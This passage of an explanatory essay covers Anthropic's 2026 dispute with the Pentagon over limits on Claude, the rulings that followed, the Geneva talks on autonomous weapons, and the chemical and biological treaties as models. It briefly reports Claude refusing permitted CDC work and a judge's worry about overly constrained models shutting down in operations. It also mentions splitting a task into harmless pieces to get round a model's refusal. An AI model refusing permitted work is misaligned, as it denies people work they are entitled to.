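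On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The statement defined fully autonomous weapons as systems which "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. This is narrower than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that a human supervises. A system like Lavender would also fall outside Amodei's definition, because an officer approves each name, however briefly. Amodei wrote that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things.

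He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers. He did not argue that a machine should never decide to kill. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he called the partially autonomous ones in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

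Better models and better oversight would answer both objections. Amodei opposed mass domestic surveillance for a different reason. He called it incompatible with democratic values, and greater accuracy would not change that. In a January essay, he had also called for "bright red lines" on both autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is close to Suarez's fear of a ruler who no longer needs soldiers. But in the negotiations, the argument he pressed about weapons was reliability.

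A software company can speak about reliability with some authority, since it knows better than its customers how its models fail. But an objection based on reliability holds only until the machines improve, as Gubrud noted of campaigners' complaints about inaccurate robots. A supporter of the remorse rule would object even to a perfectly reliable Claude.

### From a contract term to a blacklisting

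The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

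Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of military contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

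He refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do *any* business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two procurement laws. Soon after, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

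Negotiations had not quite ended when Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That day, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the designation.

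### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Trump wrote that it is up to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints to decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces.

Anthropic's critics have a good argument, despite their insults. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to follow dozens of companies' rules in combat, and the next company's rules might be worse than Anthropic's. For example, a chief executive who disliked an ally could forbid the use of his software to defend it.

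The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. That would be terrible for a crew with seconds to respond. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage terms.

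Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

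Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the government's right to decide how to fight does not oblige every company to help. Anthropic stated its terms in advance and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin wrote in an earlier ruling that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that secretly tampers with a weapon, but much weaker against one that openly declines to sell it.

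Congress had not voted to allow fully autonomous weapons. Under "any lawful use", the decision to allow them would fall mostly to the defense secretary, who answers to an elected president but is appointed.

### What "any lawful use" permits

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. If so, accepting Anthropic's limit would have barely restricted the military's plans. But Parnell was describing what the Pentagon wanted in February 2026, and his statement does not prevent it from developing such weapons later.

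"Any lawful use" does not restrict the Pentagon much either, because neither international humanitarian law nor US policy bans autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon could get Claude to fly a drone, it could let the drone find and attack people by itself, subject to the law of war and Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes and can change. A supplier that agrees to follow whatever policy is in force therefore lets its customer change the terms after signing. To prevent this, the supplier would have to copy the current safeguards into the contract and state that they still apply if the policy changes.

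A promise of "human responsibility" would at least identify someone to blame, but it may be less strict than it sounds, because a commander can accept responsibility for a hundred attacks without seeing a single target. "Human involvement" could require even less, because launching the drone would count as involvement.

The table compares these phrases with Anthropic's limit, as Amodei defined it, and with a stricter clause that a supplier could ask for.

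| Contract term | Drone searches and attacks alone | Drone does the same, but an operator can stop it | Software lists people and an officer approves each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limit | Forbids | Seems to permit | Permits |
| Any lawful use | Permits if the attack obeys the law of war | Same | Same |
| Human responsibility | Permits if a commander answers for it | Same | Same |
| A human must approve each target | Forbids | Forbids | Permits, even after 20 seconds |

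Anthropic's limit rules out only the first of these uses, so the two sides went to court over a fairly small part of what worries campaigners.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Because Hegseth's January order covered all AI contracts, any company that signed a new one, including OpenAI, presumably had to accept "any lawful use" in some form.

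OpenAI's deal reportedly also included a "safety layer". In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He had just lost the Pentagon's business to a competitor, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. Unlike a contract, a technical barrier could in principle block a forbidden request before the model answers it. Its effectiveness would depend on who controls the settings and whether the software can detect that a request comes from a weapon.

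The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts, and the judges reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and she thought the government's conduct showed that it did not fear this. The government had kept negotiating after the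 designation, and by April it was discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in this case defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas read the definition to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, and held that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny reports. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting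 down and making military operations fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and subversion and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

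On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not seem to have answered by early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. Neither court had to decide whether a machine may decide to kill.

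### Could Anthropic have enforced its limit?

Lin called the restriction on Claude Gov "a purely contractual limit". Once the model is running on military networks, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read what the military types into it. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an officer connected Claude to a drone and let it pick targets, Anthropic might never find out, or might learn of it from a contractor or a journalist.

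These facts helped Anthropic in Lin's court, because a company that cannot access a model in use cannot sabotage it during a battle. They also mean that the limit depended on the Pentagon's honesty. If Anthropic had built a way to detect and stop forbidden uses, its limit would have been more effective, but the company would have looked much more like the risk that Michael described. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this dilemma worse, because it means a supplier's good intentions are no defence.

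A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. Katsas relied on this power when he rejected Anthropic's argument that it had no remote "kill switch". The Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Trained refusals can block legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

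The Pentagon tests each new version of a model before using it and could reject one that refused too much. It could also get around a refusal by dividing up the task, as a poisoner does with robots in Asimov's novel The Naked Sun. If a model only labels vehicles in photographs, nothing in the photographs shows whether the labels go to a pilot or straight to a launcher.

Anthropic can still stop selling, which gives it more power the harder its product is to replace. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, but it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. A company with the best model therefore has some leverage, at least until a competitor catches up.

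Anthropic's refusal would have more effect if all the leading companies insisted on the same limit. The D.C. Circuit's ruling discourages this, and Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon. That would remove another means of enforcement, since a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model relies heavily on public attention to enforce its limits.

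A better contract would let an independent inspector inside the government read the risk scores and report breaches, so the supplier would not need access to military secrets. Even then, the limit would cover only Anthropic's product, and the Pentagon could put a rival's model in the same drone or write the software itself without breaking any promise to Anthropic.

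## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

A treaty, unlike a company's contract, could bind the army of every government that joined it. Governments have been discussing such a treaty in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

### From the Heyns report to the experts' group

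Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised autonomous weapons with the Human Rights Council in an April 2013 report. He urged governments to suspend work on the weapons until they had agreed on rules. In the extracts in Bobillier's ICRC teaching case, Heyns starts from an assumption he finds in most legal and moral codes, that humans should make the decision to take a life. He warns that taking humans out of the loop "also risks taking humanity out of the loop".

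He foresaw two problems that are still unsolved. The first is that autonomous weapons combine technologies with many other uses, which makes them harder to restrict than most weapons. Some experts already wanted rules about how armies use these weapons instead of rules about hardware. The second is that the existing duty to review the legality of new weapons would not help much, because each state reviews its own weapons and nobody can make it publish the result.

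The discussion soon moved to the CCW, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Informal meetings ran from 2014 to 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, and it has met every year since. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The phrase is awkward because it had to suit both governments that wanted a treaty and those that did not.

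### What consensus does to the bargaining

The CCW has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

This veto is most useful to a government content with the law as it stands. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia gets roughly that if the talks fail. Supporters of a treaty gain nothing from failure, so they usually give way. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but it had accepted the weakened text.

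According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. It did gain a protocol in 2003, but that is about clearing up explosives after a war. The consensus rule does have an advantage, because whatever the parties adopt has the consent of the states that build the weapons, which a text passed by majority vote might not.

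Campaigners and governments cite several figures for the size of the majority, each measuring something different. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that favour a legally binding instrument of some kind. By September, 76 had said they were ready to start negotiating, 70 of them CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The largest figure, 163, is the number of states that backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Assembly can decide by vote, but its resolutions on this subject are not binding, and a state can support one without wanting a ban. The UN General Assembly resolution of 2025 reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and recognises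 that new technologies might help to protect civilians.

### The experts' report of September 2026, clause by clause

The experts' group met formally for 30 days over three years. It officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but finished in the early hours of Saturday because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed to "stop the clock". The report is not a treaty and creates no new obligations.

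On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the report's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. An army therefore could not exempt a gun with an automatic setting by pointing out that it also has a manual one.

The definition leaves another kind of loophole. The chair explained that if the people planning or carrying out an attack have picked a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, the weapon may choose among them without counting as autonomous. It is not enough for them to pick a category of target. This resembles the American exemption for a missile fired at a column of tanks, and it has the same weakness if the column scatters before the missile arrives. Because the explanation is in the chair's statement rather than the report,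 a government could also later argue that it had agreed only to the report's wording.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibited using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). These uses are already unlawful. The last prohibition also excludes very few weapons, because an army can use almost any weapon lawfully somewhere. A drone that attacks every large vehicle it sees would endanger civilians in a town but might be lawful over a stretch of desert that holds only enemy tanks.

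A second prohibition covers weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". This is more useful because it applies to each attack rather than to the weapon in general. But the attacking army itself would normally judge what its commander could have anticipated.

**Making and selling.** The December draft included a clause against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair deleted a paragraph on these matters on 3 September. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the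 deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address the danger that exported weapons end up with someone other than the intended recipient. References to design and development were also removed. The remaining rules mostly concern use, so an army could build thousands of drones that hunt people and face the question of legality only when it launched them.

**Human control.** Supporters of a treaty did win the inclusion of "human control" in the final report, which affirms that complying with the law requires both human control and human judgement. In March the American delegation had refused the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

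Its practical value depends on the measures that go with it. The December draft gave no figures for its limits on area and duration, so a month over a whole province could count as a limit. States "should" make sure that people could deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself, so a drone with no radio link would comply if it destroyed itself when its battery ran low. The weapon should not be able to change its mission "significantly" without a human, which leaves room for dispute over what is significant. The chair later replaced such vague terms with "material", which he considered more precise. Lawyers may agree, but an engineer would still not know whether extending a search by a kilometre is allowed.

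Earlier drafts allowed autonomous weapons to target only military objects, but that restriction was gone by July. The July text also did not forbid weapons that target people, and the ICRC thought this omission significantly reduced the text's effectiveness.

**Reliability.** The July draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. The chair tried to keep the terms by explaining what each would require, but the final version leaves them out. It therefore discourages weapons with unpredictable effects but does not require anyone to show that a weapon is predictable.

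**Ethics and policing.** Russia, the United States and some others also got the reference to ethical considerations removed and the scope narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law. The narrower scope matters because humanitarian law governs armed conflict, while policing falls under human rights law. The text would therefore not cover a ruler who used autonomous weapons against demonstrators, a use Heyns and Suarez feared.

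Governments interpret even the remaining text differently. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus after declaring that "control" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria accepted the same report but wanted to start negotiating a protocol based on it immediately.

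The report contains no rule that machines must not decide to kill. The Ukrainian quadcopters set to attack anything in a defined area might fail the report's test of anticipated effects, but an army could satisfy the test by choosing an area where it was confident only enemy soldiers were present.

### The November conference

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that, weeks earlier, 50 states led by Ireland had asked the conference to order 25 days of negotiations in 2027, over three sessions, with a draft protocol due that year. Bot Mutiny also reports that Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had instead proposed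 a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

Russia disrupted the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. Its objections to the rules of procedure then forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats told Reuters that they spent hours of the final night arguing over a few words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

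The seven-country proposal failed, but *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as saying that the parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Thöni told AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate". They will work by consensus, with 2028 as the target, and have not decided whether the instrument will be binding.

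Like Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, and the US also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate them, according to the Swiss press summary in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia gets most of the attention for opposing the rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed either positively or negatively. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by 2026. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, thought the parties had postponed the problem for two more years, ABC News reports.

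The new mandate is still a small step forward, because its goal is an instrument rather than just elements of one. Thöni expects the work to settle which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate. But a political declaration would also count as an instrument, and a government that dislikes the draft in 2028 can block it as easily as it could have blocked one in 2026.

### A drone that hunts riflemen, under two bans

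Almost everyone in Geneva can say that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable. They disagree widely about which ones.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are aimed at people or that people trigger by "presence, proximity or contact". It would also ban those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against targets that are military by nature, with limits on where, for how long and how often the weapons may attack.

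A Chinese working paper of 2022 divided the weapons differently. It defined an unacceptable weapon as one that carries a lethal payload, is under no human control at any stage of its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances or targets, and can learn in ways that take it beyond what people expected. The list seems to be cumulative, so a weapon with only four of the features would not count as unacceptable. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but humans must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time.

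With current technology, an operator could draw a two-kilometre square around part of the front line and load a target profile that matches a person carrying a rifle. A quadcopter would search the square for half an hour and attack the first match. The operator could recall it while the radio link worked, and its software would not change in flight.

| Test | Does the quadcopter meet it? |
|---|---|
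| China: lethal payload | Yes |
| China: no human control at any stage | No; a human set its task and can recall it |
| China: no way to stop it | No, as long as the link works |
| China: kills regardless of circumstances or target | No; it looks for rifles |
| China: learns beyond what people expected | No |
| ICRC: effects that users cannot adequately predict | Perhaps, as someone else may enter the square |
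| ICRC: target profile represents a person | Yes |

The ICRC would ban this drone, but China's definition of an unacceptable weapon does not cover it. If the army removes the antenna, as on the drones over Zaporizhzhia, nobody can stop the drone. It would still not be unacceptable under China's definition, because it ignores everyone without a rifle and does not learn. It would not be acceptable either, because humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon. The drone therefore fits neither of the categories in China's paper, although it is one of the weapons most likely to appear on a battlefield where both sides jam radios.

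A weapon with all five features would be useless to almost any army, because it might attack the soldiers who launched it and they could not call it off. China would lose nothing by banning such a weapon, and it could support a ban on "killer robots" while continuing to build nearly every kind its army might want.

A more charitable reading is that the major powers might sign a narrow ban and could regulate everything else separately. At the September meeting, China supported developing rules within the CCW. Its definition would put at least some limit into law, but a ban on weapons that nobody wants would not change what happens to a soldier in that square.

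The ICRC's proposal would restrict armies much more. It would forbid the quadcopter even if the drone killed fewer bystanders than the artillery it replaced. The ICRC responds that a machine aimed at people also endangers soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Better recognition software might reduce the first danger, but it would probably increase the second, because a drone that recognises people more reliably is also more useful to criminals.

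### Popes and presidents

Pope Francis told leaders at the G7 summit in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, which is one of the plainest versions of the rule. He asked them to reconsider developing autonomous weapons and eventually to ban them. His reason was close to the dignity argument, since he thought human dignity depended on people keeping proper control over the choices AI programs make.

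His successor, Leo XIV, has pressed for quick action before the weapons become too common to regulate. On 30 October 2026, according to Catholic World News, he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Taken literally, this is a weaker demand than Francis's, because even an operator with half a second to veto a shot is overseeing the weapon. Leo probably did not mean to endorse that.

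The Holy See is a party to the CCW and has the same veto as Russia. It can use that veto to block a treaty, but not to get one adopted.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

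If Bessent is right, the two strongest military powers accept some form of the rule, and each could remind the other of it in a crisis. But "involved" is a very weak word. It covers the officer who approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds and anyone who launches a drone that hunts for nine hours. Without a text, neither government can show the other which decisions they promised to involve humans in. Joe Biden and Xi did better on a much narrower question in November 2024, when the White House published their shared view that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

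### Negotiating somewhere else

Because the need for consensus has delayed the talks for so long, some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. A group of willing governments could negotiate on their own, as others did on landmines and cluster munitions, or a majority in the General Assembly could vote to open talks.

Stop Killer Robots also points to a route inside the convention. Article 8 lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views, and if a majority of at least 65 agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Human Rights Watch counts 70 parties in favour of negotiations, so there may already be a majority. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus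 in 1980, so Russia could argue that it can still veto the protocol at the end.

The main reason to leave is that participants could write the rule they want. A hundred governments could ban weapons that target people, set numerical limits on duration and area, and restore the clauses on manufacture and transfer. Their armies would have to comply, and so would their companies, which might make it harder for other countries to buy parts. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva, and drones can change a lot in two years.

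The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. Such a treaty would not have stopped the Molniya at the petrol station, and a country at war with a state outside the treaty might be reluctant to join. Britain argues that the CCW is "uniquely suited" to the work and that any future process needs legal, military and technical expertise. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and might use a rival process as an excuse to stop cooperating in the CCW. Governments could also end up with two definitions of an autonomous weapon, and a manufacturer would choose the one that suited its product.

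The objection about absent powers is weaker than it looks, because the Geneva talks have not yet produced a limit that constrains those powers, even with them present. Russia accepted the September report but maintained that each state should decide how humans control its weapons. The choice is therefore between a weak text with Russia and a stronger one without it. A supporter of the rule could reasonably prefer the second, even though compliance would be hard to check under either.

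Governments that want a ban don't have to choose between the CCW and a separate treaty before 2028. They could draft their own treaty while they take part in the CCW's work, and open it for signature if the two years produce only a declaration. A draft would also give other governments a reason not to block agreement in the CCW. At present a government that blocks agreement keeps the existing law, but if a hundred others had a treaty ready, it would face rules it had no part in writing. The threat would have to be credible, and the governments behind it would need to agree on what to ban.

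## The bans on chemical and biological weapons as a model

Nearly every state has renounced germ weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and poison gas under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite these treaties as models, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

### The biological weapons ban

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states agreed not to use gas or germs in war, but they could still make and store both, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A state may therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of it.

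The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Richard Nixon had already ended the country's offensive programme in 1969. Germs take days to work and may infect the army that releases them, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, a permanent member, broke the convention on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.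 Other governments had suspicions, but they didn't learn how large the programme was until scientists began to defect in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Without inspectors, a government that obeyed the treaty also could not prove it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their old weapons sites in 1991.

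Negotiators later spent years on a plan for inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violators while exposing companies' secrets and American work on biological defences. The concern about missing violators is fair, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

### The chemical weapons ban

The 1993 treaty bans chemicals by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and has a type and amount that fit that use. A list of banned substances could not include chlorine, because waterworks use it to purify drinking water. The purpose test allows that use but makes chlorine a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops a barrel of it on a town. The test also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

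Members must declare their chemical weapons, their weapons factories, and civilian plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, watch the weapons being destroyed and visit civilian plants. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member demanded one.

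Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all of the chemical weapons they declared, about 72,000 tonnes, which is the treaty's main achievement. Russia had some 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

Syria is the best-known failure. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the treaty that autumn and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away in 2014. But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the government responsible for that attack and for others with chlorine.

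Russia then vetoed an extension of that investigation. The OPCW's members can decide by vote, so in 2018 a majority gave the organisation the power to name attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. That was a mild punishment for gassing a town, but the inspectors did produce evidence that other governments could act on, which would not have been possible under the biological treaty.

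A member can also hide a small stock. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. In March 2018, according to the British government, Russian agents poisoned a former spy in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

### How autonomous weapons compare

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Low for most armies; slow and hard to control | Low against troops with masks; higher against civilians and unprepared soldiers | High, especially where the enemy jams radio links |
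| **Ease of detection** | Poor; a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant | Fairly good; stocks are bulky and gas leaves traces in soil and blood | Poor; a drone may look the same with or without a human in control |
| **Civilian uses of the technology** | Vaccines, medicines, food | Plastics, pesticides, water treatment | Cameras, navigation, self-driving cars |
| **Harm to bystanders** | Potentially unlimited if the disease spreads | Severe; gas drifts | Varies with the target, the software and the explosive |
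| **Public revulsion** | Strong | Strong | Strong towards the idea, weaker towards particular weapons |
| **Who has them** | No state admits to any; the US accuses Russia and North Korea | No declared stocks remain; North Korea, which never joined, probably has a large one | More than 20 states have defensive guns; Russia and Ukraine have tested drones that choose targets |

The row on military value probably matters most. In the Second World War the main European armies had gas but hardly used it in battle, partly because they feared retaliation and partly because it would not have helped them much. In the 1980s Iraq found that gas worked well against Iranian troops and used it repeatedly, and other governments did little in response. The taboo seems to have held best where armies had the least to gain by breaking it, which suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to maintain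 because armies badly want them.

A ban based on purpose would suit software better than a list of forbidden devices, because the same program might recognise pedestrians for a car or for a gun, and only the second use would be unlawful. But the chemical treaty also relies on quantity. Forty tonnes of an ingredient for sarin has no innocent explanation. Quantity would not help to identify weapons software, because an army needs only one copy of a program and can install it on every drone it owns.

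### The case for a ban

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, organised it. The letter compared AI researchers with chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build weapons and supported the treaties banning them. The comparison is slightly generous to chemists, since Fritz Haber directed Germany's first large chlorine attack in 1915 and still won the Nobel Prize in chemistry for 1918.

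The letter's main argument was that autonomous weapons would be cheap to make. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so if one major power built them, others would follow, and factories would soon mass-produce them, making them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Terrorists could then buy them on the black market, and dictators could use them to control their people or to kill members of one ethnic group.

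On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing the most good, one participant warned that insect-sized drones carrying poison or tiny explosives might become the cheapest way to kill large numbers of people. Another doubted that they would change much, since anyone can already kill a person with a 25-cent bullet. The first pointed out that most of the cost of shooting people is the gunman's labour, which autonomous weapons would remove.

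Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who has long supported a ban, concedes in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that a treaty would not stop a terrorist from assembling an autonomous weapon out of civilian parts. A ban could still keep arms manufacturers from producing these weapons by the million. Production on that scale is how Kalashnikovs reached so many people.

Wallach would start with the moral principle that "Only moral agents should make life and death decisions about humans" and leave the definitions until later. This principle resembles the remorse rule, although being a moral agent presumably requires more than the capacity for remorse. He would then require a designated person to authorise each attack in real time, so neither an order given in advance nor a human on the loop would be enough.

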